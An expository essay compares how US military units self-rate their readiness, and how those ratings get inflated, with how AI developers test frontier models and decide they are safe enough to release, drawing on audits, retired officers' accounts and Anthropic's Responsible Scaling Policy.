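# What inflated military readiness ratings imply for certifying AI models as ready to release

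## How military units rate their readiness and how AI developers clear a model for release

Military readiness is the ability of armed forces to fight and carry out their missions. The United States gives each unit a readiness rating, an official grade for its ability to do its wartime mission. The unit's own commander usually assigns the rating. Auditors have often found these ratings higher than records or independent tests supported. Such a gap is rating inflation, even if no one lied.

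Developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, are in a similar position. Before a release, somebody has to decide that the model is safe enough, and much of the evidence comes from the developer's own staff, who also judge it. The military's experience might be a warning about this arrangement. It might instead show that self-rating works well enough when it rests on good records, or it might be irrelevant because a tank battalion and a language model have so little in common. Choosing between those readings requires knowing what goes into a rating, who puts it there, and who can change it afterwards.

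### The C-level

An American unit's overall readiness rating is called its C-level, and the rating system began in the Army. Hull (2026) recounts in *Ready or Not* that after the Korean War, the Army tried one reporting method after another and argued over whether to rely on formulas or judgment. (Benjamin Hull is a retired Marine reserve officer who later became deputy head of the Marine Corps' readiness branch.) In August 1963 the Army settled on *Unit Readiness*, better known as Army Regulation 220-1. Divisions filled in a preprinted form every quarter, and Army headquarters collated the forms, partly on punch cards. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, liked the system and pushed the other services to adopt it.

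The grades of 1963 were largely estimates of how long a division would need to become fully combat ready. A C-1 division was ready on the day of the report. A C-2 division could be ready within 5 days if the Army filled its shortages, a C-3 division within 20 and a C-4 division within 60, while a C-5 division needed longer. A separate "readiness category" recorded how ready the Army wanted the division to be, so a reader could tell a neglected division from one that the Army had deliberately left short. Neither the category nor the fixed day counts lasted. The officer filling in the form cannot know how long a unit will need, because that depends on spare parts, training ranges and replacements that every other unit will want in the same week. Donnelly's *Army readiness reporting systems, 1945-2003* describes both the measurements and the use of the data as contentious throughout that period.

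*The Fundamentals of Military Readiness* (Herrera, 2020), a guide for members of Congress, collects the definitions for the present scale, which rates how much of its mission a unit can take on. A C-1 unit has the people, equipment and training for its full wartime mission. A C-2 unit can do most of that mission, and a C-3 unit can do many parts of it but not all. A C-4 unit needs more resources or training first, although a higher command may still order it to do part of the mission with what it has. C-5 is for units that their own service has made unavailable, for example to reorganize them. Hull translates the first four ratings into school grades, with C-1 as an A, C-2 as a B or C, C-3 as a D and C-4 as an F.

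### From a headcount to a grade

The C-level is based on four measured areas: personnel (P), equipment on hand (S), equipment condition (R) and training (T). In 1963 there were three, because equipment on hand and equipment condition were still a single area called logistics. Each area gets a grade from 1 to 4, and most of the grades are calculated arithmetically.

Hull works through a notional battalion that needs 800 people in wartime. It has 750 on its books and 40 more attached from elsewhere. It has lent out 10, and 25 are unavailable through illness, injury, leave or legal trouble. That leaves 755 people, and 755 divided by 800 is 94 percent. The joint rules, which apply to all the services, then turn the percentage into a grade:

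| Grade | Personnel available | Key equipment on hand | Key equipment working | Essential tasks trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% or more | 90% or more | 90% or more | 85% or more |
| 2 | 80–89% | 80–89% | 70–89% | 70–84% |
| 3 | 70–79% | 65–79% | 60–69% | 55–69% |
| 4 | below 70% | below 65% | below 60% | 54% or less |

The battalion is P-1 on headcount. It could lose another 35 people and still be P-1, so the single digit covers a wide range of staffing levels. A headcount also counts a private and a company commander equally, so the rules add measures for critical skills and, optionally, for rank, with slightly lower cut-offs. Hull's battalion has 114 of its 141 required leaders, or 81 percent. If the rank measure covered all of those leaders, 81 percent would fall in its second band, and the battalion would drop to P-2 because the lowest personnel measure sets the rating for the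 whole personnel area.

Units rate their equipment in a similar way, with a safeguard against misleading averages. Hull gives the example of an artillery battery with 6 cannons and 20 trucks, in which every truck works and every cannon is broken. Counted together, 20 of the 26 items work, or 77 percent, which would earn a fairly good rating of R-2 even though the battery cannot fire. The rules therefore score the few most important items separately. The cannons score zero, the trucks score 100 percent, and the lower score is the one that counts.

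By the same principle, the lowest of the four area grades sets the overall C-level, before anyone exercises judgment. A fully staffed unit with broken tanks therefore still gets a low grade. The Army took the idea from a German system of the Second World War, in which headquarters used a "combat value" to manage more than 200 divisions and to rebuild shattered ones quickly. From a page of such grades, a staff officer can see that one unit lacks people, that another lacks vehicles, and that the two together might make one unit fit to fight. This origin matters for any comparison with AI because the C-level started as a tool for moving people and equipment to where they were short, so an honest bad grade could bring help.

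A small unit's rating can change sharply when a few pieces of equipment break or are repaired. A squadron with 7 of its 10 aircraft working is R-2 (the bands for aircraft are looser than those above). If three more break down after a big exercise, the squadron falls to 40 percent, which makes it R-4 and therefore C-4, and a new report is due within 24 hours. If mechanics fix four aircraft over the next two days, the squadron rises to R-1. Nobody has misreported anything, but a reader who saw only one of these reports would get a poor idea of the squadron's readiness.

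Herrera calls training the most subjective of the four areas. Each unit has a list of mission-essential tasks, typically four to six in Hull's experience, and the commander judges the unit trained, in need of practice, or untrained on each. Herrera notes that the data behind these judgments vary a good deal between units. The rating also depends on the formula. Suppose a unit is trained on two of its five tasks, needs practice on two and is untrained on one. Under a calculation that Herrera sets out, a trained task earns 3 points, a task that needs practice 2 and an untrained one 1, so the unit has 11 of 15 possible points, or 73 percent. That would be T-2, but the untrained task lowers the rating to T-3. Hull describes a simpler rule that counts only fully trained tasks. Under that rule, the same judgments give the unit 40 percent and a rating of T-4.

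Still, this is more reliable than the older method, in which the commander picked the number of training days the unit would need to become fully ready. Hull calls the older method "incredibly subjective".

*Army Unit Status Reporting* (2010), an edition of U.S. Army Regulation 220-1, requires active units to draw their personnel and equipment figures each month from the Army's official databases. Clerks, mechanics and supply staff made most of those entries for other purposes, such as assigning people to posts or ordering parts. The commander has limited discretion, for instance in deciding which substitute items count as equipment on hand. To get a better P grade, a commander would have to find more people or falsify a record that somebody else also uses, whereas a better T grade may take only a more generous opinion.

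A further code, 6, marks an area that nobody measured. There is no C-6, so a unit cannot use the code in place of an overall rating. When a larger formation combines the reports of its subordinate units, each 6 counts as a 4, the worst grade.

### What the commander may change

A commander cannot change any of the four area grades. After the lowest-area rule sets a starting grade for the overall C-level, the commander compares it with the written definitions and may raise or lower it to the level whose definition fits best.

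The 2010 Army rules limited how far a commander could change a unit's C-level, depending on the commander's rank. (The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2022) has since replaced that edition.) A battalion or brigade commander could change it by one level without approval. A two-level change needed approval from above, by a colonel or civilian equivalent for a battalion and by a general or civilian equivalent for a brigade, and the report had to include the reasons. Division commanders and other generals could change their own units' ratings by two levels without approval. Only Army headquarters could approve a three-level change, from C-4 to C-1 or the reverse.

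Suppose a battalion is P-1, S-1, R-1 and T-3. The rule makes its overall rating C-3. A commander who thinks the troops are better than the task list suggests could report C-2 on personal authority, or C-1 with a colonel's agreement. Either way, the T-3 stays in the report. The U.S. Space Force is stricter and has units request a waiver before raising an overall C-level. As of 2020, Herrera notes, the law required the Department of Defense to give Congress a summary of each upgrade and downgrade, with the commander's rationale.

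There is a good case for this discretion because the formula leaves out a great deal. Hull notes, for example, that the system does not measure how well a unit's members know and trust one another. A commander may know that a battalion at 78 percent strength is excellent, or that one at 95 percent is deteriorating. But discretion is also the most obvious way for optimism to inflate a rating. How often that happens has to be judged by comparing reported readiness with tested performance.

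Besides reporting a C-level, commanders say directly whether the unit can do its mission. They answer "yes", "qualified yes" or "no", first for each essential task and then for the mission as a whole. Under the Army's 2010 rules, a single "no" on a task made the answer for the whole mission "no"; otherwise, the majority of the task answers decided it. A commander who reported both C-4 and "yes" had to explain how both could be true.

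The meaning of the middle answer, "qualified yes", has changed. In the 2010 rules, a "yes" was supposed to rest on demonstrated performance whenever possible, and a "qualified yes" meant that the commander expected the unit to succeed but nobody had yet seen it do so. By 2019, in the definition that Herrera reproduces, a "qualified yes" meant that the unit could do all or most of the task under most conditions, with the shortfalls spelled out. Because the answer now describes partial ability instead of missing evidence, it is no longer obvious which answer fits an untested unit. Hull regards these mission answers as the weakest part of the system, mainly because each service wrote its own tasks and standards, so a "yes" from one kind of unit is hard to compare with a "yes" from another.

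### From the unit to Congress

Thousands of units report monthly, and again whenever their status changes significantly, to the Defense Readiness Reporting System, a classified network of databases that the Department of Defense phased in between 2004 and 2006. An older system, from around 1980, focused on resources. In *Independent Review of DoD's Readiness Reporting System*, a study ordered by Congress, Tillson, Atwell and colleagues (2000) urged the department to have commands also report on the tasks they could perform. The new system added mission assessments, and the older resource reports later moved into it.

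The law governing the readiness reporting system requires objective, accurate and timely measurement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* points out that the law lists what the department must measure but lets it choose the metrics.

A readiness report starts with the commander and passes up the chain of command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Force Readiness Reporting* (2011) makes the higher commands and the service chiefs responsible for monitoring the data for accuracy and starting corrections. These people belong to the same service, and their own standing may depend on the units below them. The instruction also requires a yearly audit of unit identification codes, the registry entries that identify each unit, but that audit does not test the grades.

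The Joint Staff combines unit reports with the views of the regional and functional commands to judge whether the forces as a whole could carry out the national strategy. An office under the Secretary of Defense then drafts the report to Congress, circulates it within the department for checking, and delivers the final version to the defense committees. As of 2020, it did this twice a year. *Title 10 Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code also requires the Secretary to brief Congress after the first and third quarters.

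GAO's *Military Readiness* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the department did not have to report exact percentages to anyone outside it. Hull's battalion at 94 percent would have appeared as a 1, and so would a battalion at 90 or 100. Longer reports did not solve the loss of detail. Two of the reports from 2012 and 2013 ran to 443 and 497 pages, and by 2016 most of the report was classified.

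Senior commanders and civilian leaders decide whether a unit goes to war. The C-level is one input, and they may send a C-4 unit if they have nothing better. Congress also uses the levels when it sets the defense budget.

### How a developer clears a model

AI developers have no shared scale like the military's C-levels. Each writes its own release rules, which differ in their details, so the process is easiest to explain by following an imaginary model through the usual steps.

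The process begins before the model exists. The developer publishes a frontier safety framework, its rules for testing dangerous capabilities and for deciding which safeguards a release needs. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, and another the ability to break into well-defended computer networks. The exact wording varies by developer, and developers revise it. In general risk management, this stage is planning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes planning as setting the scope, the objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk. The next steps are identifying risks, analyzing them, evaluating them against the criteria, and reducing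 them until they are acceptable.

When the model is fully or nearly trained, the developer's staff test its capabilities. They may ask it expert-level virology questions, run it on a practice network to see how far it gets, or compare how people do on a task with and without its help. Outside testers sometimes take part, with whatever access and time the developer allows. The results depend heavily on how much effort the testers put in. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a frontier system can do varies with its context, its prompts, its tools and the other systems around it. A model may therefore score low because it is harmless or because the testers prompted it poorly.

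Next, the developer's staff compare the results with the threshold. For Hull's battalion, anyone with the table can turn 94 percent into P-1, but no table shows whether 61 percent on a virology test amounts to "real help for an untrained person". The test gives a number and the threshold describes a real-world effect, so the staff have to argue from one to the other.

If they conclude that the imaginary model has crossed the biological threshold, or that they cannot rule it out, the framework calls for safeguards. The developer might train the model to refuse certain requests, add separate programs that screen questions and answers, restrict who may use it, and tighten security to prevent thieves from copying it. Staff or hired attackers then try to get around these measures, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find.

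All of this should come together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The developer of a weak model can argue that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. The developer of the imaginary model can't, and must argue instead that the safeguards will hold against the people likely to attack them. The stated use matters because a case for offering the model through a monitored website gives little support for letting anyone download it. A person with their own copy can strip out the safeguards. Developers vary in how formally they write a safety case, and some spread the argument over several documents.

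The model then reaches the release gate, a decision point where it must meet set conditions before the developer deploys it. The developer's leadership typically decides, often on the advice of an internal safety group. It can approve the release, ask for more tests or stronger safeguards, or limit the release to fewer users. Around the time of release, the developer publishes a report, usually called a system card, that gives test results and describes the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that the use of such documents is uneven across the industry and that most organizations do not list possible misuses systematically. They also argue that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management, and that most existing AI standards predate systems this general.

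| Step | Military: evidence from | Military: decision by | AI: evidence from | AI: decision by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the scale | Service and joint staffs | Service and joint headquarters | Developer's staff, outside research | Developer |
| Measuring | Official databases; the commander for training | Fixed percentage bands | Developer's testers, some outside testers | Developer's staff, against the threshold |
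| Judging the whole | The four area grades, the commander's knowledge of the unit | Commander, with approval for large changes | Safety case by the developer's staff | Developer's leadership |
| Putting it to use | Ratings, war plans | Senior commanders and civilian leaders | Safety case, advice of internal safety group | Developer's leadership |
| Telling outsiders | Unit reports | Defense Department, for Congress | Test results, safeguard descriptions | Developer, for the public |

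A battalion commander rates the battalion on a scale that other people wrote, using numbers that come mostly from other people's records, and someone else decides whether the battalion deploys. A developer may fill all of these roles for its own model, which would give it more freedom than the commander has. If ratings drift upward even within the commander's limits, a developer's ratings deserve at least as much suspicion, although companies may have different reasons than the military for inflating them.

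The military system also keeps a better record of its judgment calls. When a commander raises a C-3 to a C-2, the area grade that produced the C-3 stays in the report, and Congress is supposed to be told of the change. A developer that decides its model falls just short of a threshold usually has no computed grade to overrule. Outside readers can dispute the reasoning if the developer has published it, but they cannot count how often judgment changed the result or in which direction.

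## The case that self-reported ratings rise above the facts

On the most pessimistic reading of the military record, ratings drift upward wherever a low rating would hurt the person who gives it. This can happen even if few officers lie. Some report things they know to be false, but others believe their own hopeful reports, and others follow every rule and still give the reader the wrong impression. In all three cases, the unit looks readier on a summary slide than it is. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because punishing liars does nothing about an officer who sincerely expects the spare parts to arrive on Monday.

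If this reading is right, a developer with honest, careful staff could still release models based on safety judgments that are too favorable.

### More requirements than days

In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015), both retired Army officers who were professors at the U.S. Army War College, explain how outright false reporting starts. They begin with Wong's 2002 tally of all the training that higher headquarters required of company commanders. It came to 297 days a year, but commanders had only 256 days available for training. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general found that companies going through the deployment cycle could not finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks at any of the 16 locations inspected.

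Wong and Gerras connect these two findings to dishonesty by asking what such a company can report. It can admit that it has not met every requirement, or it can submit an inaccurate report. In their account, the Army rarely accepts the admission. A commander cannot say, for example, that the unit is too busy for sexual assault prevention training this quarter. So officers decide which requirements they will meet and which they will only report as met. Each headquarters keeps adding requirements that it believes are important, and the Army seldom drops old ones.

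To find out how officers coped, the two researchers held discussions with scores of them and some civilians. They met captains at two Army posts, majors at a third, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. The discussions tended to open with denials, and admissions usually began after about 20 minutes. One captain described a short online course that every soldier had to take. His unit had too few computers, so a nine-member squad would send its smartest member to take the course nine times and bring back nine certificates. Another captain's unit did its quarterly sexual assault prevention training by gathering the platoons around their radios and telling them, in three words, not to touch girls.

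Most of these stories concern compliance paperwork, which does not feed directly into a C-level. In one story closer to those ratings, a captain had told logistics meetings for months that 90 percent of the unit's vehicles were good to go, while believing that all of them would break down if ordered to move the next day. Ninety percent is the lowest figure that earns the top grade for equipment condition.

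Wong and Gerras do not think these officers are unusually bad people. They borrow the term "ethical fading" from the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who used it for the way the moral side of a decision drops out of view. An officer's first false signature may feel wrong, but after enough of them, signing is just a way to get through the paperwork. Ticking a box is also easier than lying to a superior's face. Many officers also had reasons that sounded decent. One captain falsified a report about a bomb blast by changing how far away one person had been standing. The accurate distance could have forced the unit to evacuate a lieutenant in the middle of a handover, and the captain feared that soldiers would die without a leader.

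Pentagon staff who received the reports said they distrusted the data, and one admitted to having submitted the same sort of data from a unit. An insider can therefore discount a reported 100 percent. But the Army also uses these figures to answer questions from Congress, whose members may not know how much to discount them.

The study cannot show how common any of this is. Its participants were not a representative sample, and Wong and Gerras do not explain how they chose them. They also do not count how many had filed false reports or what share of reports was false. Their statement that Army officers lie in the routine performance of their duties therefore rests on participants' admissions. These came from several ranks and places, so a few bad units are unlikely to explain them. The problem is also old. In a 1970 War College study, officers at every rank sampled, from first lieutenant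 to brigadier general, saw inaccurate reporting as rampant.

Some officers also said that they lied selectively. One was relaxed about information that disappeared into a staff office but careful with anything that a senior commander would see or that concerned a mission-essential task. If most officers behave this way, they should report C-levels more honestly than they complete training certificates. But Wong and Gerras point out that officers disagree about what is trivial enough to lie about. Some thought it fine to keep quiet about an accidental weapon discharge, while others considered that a serious breach of discipline.

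The same thing could happen inside a developer only if its framework required something that staff could not deliver in time and the company made it unacceptable to say so. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described the first condition. When it published the third version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that one company acting alone might find the safeguards for the highest capability levels impossible to implement. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite said that Anthropic's leadership thought its models might well reach those levels within two years. The employee saw no plausible way to secure them against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree.

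The second condition did not hold in the same way. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined the missing safeguards so that compliance was easy, which is close to what the Army officers did with their training, but it chose to change the policy openly. It had also disclosed small lapses from the policy's first year, such as finishing evaluations three days late. Unlike a battalion commander, who cannot rewrite the training regulations, a developer can rewrite its own framework, so its reports can stay truthful even if the standard behind them becomes easier to meet.

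*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also says that Anthropic's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures" as the company prepared for the higher levels. This is one person's impression, but that person worked on the policy full-time and supports the company's new approach.

### Working to the number

Hull quotes a law named after the American social scientist Donald T. Campbell: the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. Campbell added that using the number this way would also distort the activity it was meant to track. In the Vietnam War, for example, the US military began counting enemy bodies because its earlier casualty estimates were unbelievably high. It then judged battalions by the count, which gave them a reason to produce bodies.

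Readiness ratings have no formal link to pay or promotion, and the Marine Corps and other services teach commanders that a rating is not a scorecard. According to Hull, commanders are intensely competitive and tend to see it as one anyway. If several vehicles break down in an exercise, the unit can wait to enter them in the maintenance system until the next morning, when other vehicles are due to come out of repair, so its reported percentage of working vehicles never drops. The records end up accurate, but for one night they show broken vehicles as working. Hull admits that the line between careful management and gaming is hard to draw.

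Units also manage their resources to stay just above a grade boundary. In Hull's experience, units with the top grade generally sit at 90 to 93 percent, and those with the second grade at around 87. The offices that handle personnel, supply, maintenance and training all know the cut-offs, and none wants to be the one that lowers the unit's grade. A unit with 91 of its 100 key vehicles working is correctly rated R-1, but two more breakdowns would make it R-2. A general who sees top grades for ten such units may think they have far more slack than they do, even though every figure is correct.

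Hull does not consider this inherently bad. He compares it to teaching to the test, which does little harm if the test is good. Outsiders cannot easily check how tightly units bunch above the boundaries, because the unit-level data are classified.

Campbell's law would apply inside a developer if a test score decided whether a model needed costly safeguards, and if people who wanted the release could influence the score. Without falsifying anything, testers could stop looking for better prompts once the model had scored below the threshold, or they could test an earlier version that happened to score lower. Keeping a model just under a threshold would also require a clear threshold, and Anthropic found its own capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Staff could tell that some models had come close to a threshold, but not whether they had crossed it. An ambiguous threshold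 is harder to stay just below, but it leaves more to the judgment of people who may want a particular answer.

There is better evidence that a framework can distort the work itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic's effort to meet one of its security standards concentrated on a handful of measures, mainly a limit on how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a model harder to steal. The author thinks this was a pretty good bet but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have made it safer in general, a loss the author does not measure.

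Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some believed it required protection even against technically skilled employees with authorized access to the model, and others believed it did not. The author thinks Anthropic probably met the easier version even without the new limits on data. Two employees could therefore have honestly given opposite answers about whether the company met its standard. An executive who heard only the "yes" might have assumed it covered insiders.

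*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and ignore its spirit. Still, targets can do good. The author believes the policy has made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) than they would otherwise have been, at least for the dangerous uses it singled out.

### Counting what has not arrived

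Optimistic commanders often count help that has not yet arrived. Hull imagines a commander who reports a unit as ready because 50 new privates are due from training school next week. In a battalion that needs 800 people and has 700, those privates would raise the headcount from 87.5 percent to almost 94 percent of the requirement, enough to move the rating from P-2 to P-1. They will probably arrive, but in an emergency, when the rating matters most, a higher command could easily send them to another unit. Equipment stored overseas is also uncertain, since an enemy could destroy it or stop the unit from reaching it.

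In some cases, the rules let a squadron take account of aircraft that it expects to have back from repair within a set time. Hull thinks this could also be gamed, because someone has to predict when the mechanics will finish.

Sometimes the reporting schedule makes accurate reporting impossible. A colonel told Wong and Gerras about a brigade commander who had to turn in a report every Friday. The battalions therefore reported on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday, so the companies were describing events that had not happened yet. Everyone involved knew this, and the companies made their best guess.

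A developer could overstate a model's readiness if its release review accepted plans as evidence. The safety case might rely on a filter that engineers expect to finish by launch day, or on an outside test with results due next month. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, a public roadmap lists the safeguards the company hopes to build, and regular Risk Reports describe those already active. This separation helps readers of the documents, but it can't stop an executive in a release meeting from treating a planned filter as if it were already running.

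### Standards that wear down

A rating can also become too generous even when everyone applies the same rules as before. Hull describes a live-fire training range that one of the services built as a severe test for ground combat units. Safety rules set the firing positions and routes in advance. Over the years, so many units used the range that they left visible marks on the ground at the positions and along the routes, and officers and sergeants came back several times in their careers. The exercise still taught useful skills, but it had become scripted. Senior leaders who remembered it as a hard test could easily assume that a unit that passed was as good as theirs had been.

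In other cases, people stop following a rule that is still in force. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and Hull compares it to a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit on a road where the police ignore anyone driving under 65. He recalls a training event that units had to hold every two years. When senior leaders asked whether this was happening, staff showed them charts of how many events each part of the organization had held. One part looked impressive because it had held twice as many as another. But the charts, which anyone could have drawn in good faith, left out how many events each part was required to hold, and the part that looked impressive had held only half of its required number.

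At a developer, the equivalent would be staff continuing to use a test that no longer distinguished safe models from dangerous ones, or an exception for one release becoming normal practice for the next. Some of Anthropic's tests have also lost their value, but this weakened its case for safety instead of inflating it. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low.

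Slower tests have a different weakness, which is that their results can be out of date by the time they finish. Anthropic notes that more powerful models are available by the time a long laboratory study of biological risk is complete. If a developer cited a reassuring study of an old model in the safety case for a new one, the result would be accurate but about the wrong model.

### Bad news on its way up

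Admiral John M. Richardson, a former head of the US Navy, once described in a talk what happened when he asked his staff a question. As Hull retells it, a staff officer and some experts would write a hard-hitting briefing, which they then had to present to several layers of superiors, each of whom softened the language and conclusions a little more. By the time the briefing reached the admiral, it was "tapioca". Hull estimates that a single meeting of about 20 top defense leaders can require around 60 preliminary briefings, so there are many chances to soften the message.

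An expert might write that a squadron cannot do its mission before June. One superior might change this to "faces serious challenges until June", and the next to "is on course to recover by summer". Each could defend the edit, and neither would have lied, but the admiral would now hear that things are going well.

The layers between experts and senior leaders do have a purpose. Hull points out that a senior leader cannot absorb everything, that experts can get carried away, and that the people in between may know something useful. He advises leaders to occasionally dig into a subject without warning, with the original staff in the room.

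Managers at a developer could soften test findings if several layers of them separated the testers from the people who approve a release, and if they had reason to avoid annoying their superiors. Large developers are at least complicated enough for this. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes Anthropic's work against jailbreaks as spread across many parts of the company, with different reporting lines, priorities and beliefs, though it doesn't mention anyone watering down a finding.

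### Why the errors would lean upward

Most of these habits could push ratings down as easily as up. Hull describes military services that make their forces look less ready to win more money, for example by setting standards too high or rounding fractions down. He also describes commanders who refuse to call any unit ready until it has passed a major exercise. He thinks these skeptics nearly cancel out the commanders who inflate ratings, leaving only a small upward bias. He gives no figures to support this, so settling the question requires comparing reports with independent tests.

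The pessimistic reading depends on errors running in one direction, and the rater's own interest is a reason to expect that they do. A colonel told Wong and Gerras that American commanders' ratings of the foreign units they worked with dropped to red when a new American commander arrived. The ratings had climbed back to green by the time that commander left, and both the low rating and the high one made the commander look good.

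A developer's interest is usually easier to predict than an Army unit's. A unit that reports C-4 may receive people and spare parts, whereas a developer that finds its own model unsafe gets extra work and a delay while its competitors carry on. On this argument, developers would overrate the safety of their models more consistently than units overrate their readiness.

Anthropic is a counterexample. In May 2025, it turned on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had therefore accepted the less flattering judgment while the facts were in doubt. But Anthropic also describes the cost of those safeguards as reasonable. The post's author expected that meeting the next level's requirements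 on time, by contrast, could mean pausing development for years.

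## The case that self-reported ratings are usable when tied to records

Hull describes most of the bad habits in the previous section, yet he thinks the ratings are good enough to use. Before he joined the Marine Corps' readiness branch, he managed the rollout of its reporting software, and he later moved to the Pentagon to bring some of the branch's work to the other services. He has a stake in the system, but he has also seen far more of its data than his readers can. He believes that optimistic commanders distort the ratings only slightly, and that better records have made the distortion easier to see.

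### Errors in both directions

Hull believes that outright fraud is rare because military culture strongly discourages falsifying records. This is hard to reconcile with what officers told Wong and Gerras, although most of those stories were about compliance paperwork, not C-levels.

His better argument is about how units now fill in their reports. Before a unit's staff begin, the software loads figures from the systems that track the unit's structure, people, equipment and training. The staff check these figures, correct any that are wrong, and add comments to explain the changes. The source systems keep their own figures, so an analyst at headquarters can compare them with the unit's report.

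Suppose a battalion needs 800 people and the personnel system lists 712, or 89 percent, which is a P-2. The staff change the number to 722, which raises the grade to P-1. The change may be correct, since ten soldiers could have arrived that morning. An analyst can see that ten people moved the grade and can ask for the soldiers' orders. But the analyst would not notice a unit that waits overnight to log its broken vehicles, because the report would match the wrong figure already in the maintenance system.

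Hull says the ratings form a balanced bell curve, with strict commanders offsetting most of the optimists. However, the curve would be just as balanced if every commander rated their unit slightly too high, and its center would then be too high. Analysts can check the center against personnel and maintenance records, but the training grade rests largely on the commander's own judgment.

Even if the errors cancel, that helps some users more than others. Suppose 50 of 100 battalions are ready, but five unready ones report that they are ready and five ready ones report that they are not. Congress still gets the correct total of 50, but a general who goes to war with the 50 battalions reported as ready takes five that cannot do the job.

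A developer is in the general's position because it releases particular models, not an average of them. If its staff are too strict about one model and too lenient about the next, delaying the first does not reduce the harm from the second.

Nobody without a clearance can check Hull's claim about the bell curve, because the real unit data are classified and he invented the unit figures in his book for illustration. Hull complains that this secrecy can get in the way of studying the subject. His account still deserves some weight because he worked with the real numbers.

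### Standards that few units could meet

Hull recalls a meeting about fighter training where one participant insisted that no squadron was ready until it had been through the equivalent of Red Flag. In this large Air Force exercise, crews fly over instrumented ranges against aircraft dedicated to playing the enemy and ground equipment that imitates enemy defenses. Hull bluntly disagreed. Red Flag does not have room for every Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps fighter squadron to attend regularly. The services normally send handpicked pilots, who then teach their home squadrons what they learned.

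If Red Flag were the minimum standard, most squadrons would be rated unready, and a planner could no longer tell a squadron that could fly patrols tomorrow from one with no working aircraft. Hull applies the same reasoning to the Army's National Training Center and its Marine Corps counterpart. He doesn't object to the tough exercises that some units must pass before they deploy. He thinks these can be just as rigorous, but they fit the particular deployment and don't depend on a place at one crowded site.

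This is a good argument against making the most expensive test compulsory, but it does not show that a squadron's own rating is as accurate as a Red Flag result. The services could find out how well ratings predict performance by sending a random sample of squadrons to Red Flag. Handpicked pilots would not work for this because they are probably better than their squadrons as a whole.

Hull is also impatient with people who would discard the system because it leaves something out. He asks whether it makes sense to throw away 19 variables the military can measure because it can't measure a twentieth. He adds that no measurement could guarantee victory over an enemy who thinks and adapts.

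It makes sense to keep the 19 measurements, but the 20th may matter more than Hull's arithmetic suggests. His artillery battery with no working cannons was unready however well its trucks ran. A single failure like that can make a unit unready whether or not anyone measures it. A commander with 19 good measurements knows a lot about the unit, but not whether the missing one would reveal such a failure.

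### What GAO found when commanders had to supply data

Congress ordered a new readiness reporting system in 1999 because it wanted more objective measures. Ten years later, after the Pentagon had committed about $96.5 million to the system, GAO found the new measures less objective and precise than the old ones. The new system relied on commanders' answers of "yes", "qualified yes" or "no".

In 2010, the Army and Marine Corps tightened their rules for rating units' readiness for assigned missions, which may differ from the missions the units were designed for. An artillery battalion might have to guard roads, for example. Until then, commanders had estimated how effective their units would be without having to supply any data. The Army now required figures on people and equipment along with the commander's judgment, and the Marine Corps required those plus figures on training.

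GAO reviewed the changes in 2011. Its auditors analyzed reports from both services and visited 33 Army and 20 Marine Corps units, which they did not choose at random. They concluded that the new rules had generally given decision makers more information, and more objective information. They also found many reports that did not comply with the rules.

Some Army units reported C-4 but also answered "yes" when asked whether they could do their mission. The Army's regulation called this combination illogical, and some of the reports GAO sampled lacked the required explanation. The share of C-4 units answering "yes" rose from about 14 percent in January 2009 to 21.5 percent in January 2011.

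Some of these commanders may have been too optimistic, while others may have known that the missing equipment did not matter for the job in hand. GAO did not try to distinguish these groups. It also did not count Army units with the opposite mismatch, a good C-level and a "no", so its figures don't show whether strict commanders balance the optimists. But an analyst with access to the database could make that count, because the Army keeps both answers side by side.

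The Marine Corps had a simpler rule. A unit at C-1 or C-2 had to answer "yes" or "qualified yes", and a unit at C-3 or below had to answer "no". Between 24 and 33 percent of units broke this rule in any given month. Marine Corps officials said this was partly because commanders had misunderstood the rule.

The supposedly objective figures had problems too. Some Army units counted the people they actually had, while others used the number on an official staffing document. In the Marine Corps, equipment figures loaded automatically and only certain logistics units were allowed to change them, but other units changed them too. Officials in the Marine Corps' readiness branch told GAO about these changes, which supports Hull's claim that headquarters can spot them. But the software did not prevent the changes, and its warnings did not block inconsistent reports.

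Many reports were also late or out of date. Marine Corps units submitted 2,838 reports between May 2010 and January 2011, and 49 percent arrived late, mostly by less than five days. One Army official prepared a report due on January 15 and briefed the commander on it on December 14, so the report could easily have omitted a vehicle breakdown over Christmas.

GAO tested whether units followed the reporting rules, not whether they could fight, so the late and inconsistent reports it found were not necessarily inflated.

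One of the largest gaps came from Army headquarters, which ordered units that were resetting, usually after a deployment, to report C-5 and a training grade of 5 whatever their real condition. Commanders had no say in this. Active units stayed in this phase for at least six months. The Army wanted an easy way to mark these units, but the order hid their actual training and overall readiness from Congress and much of the Pentagon.

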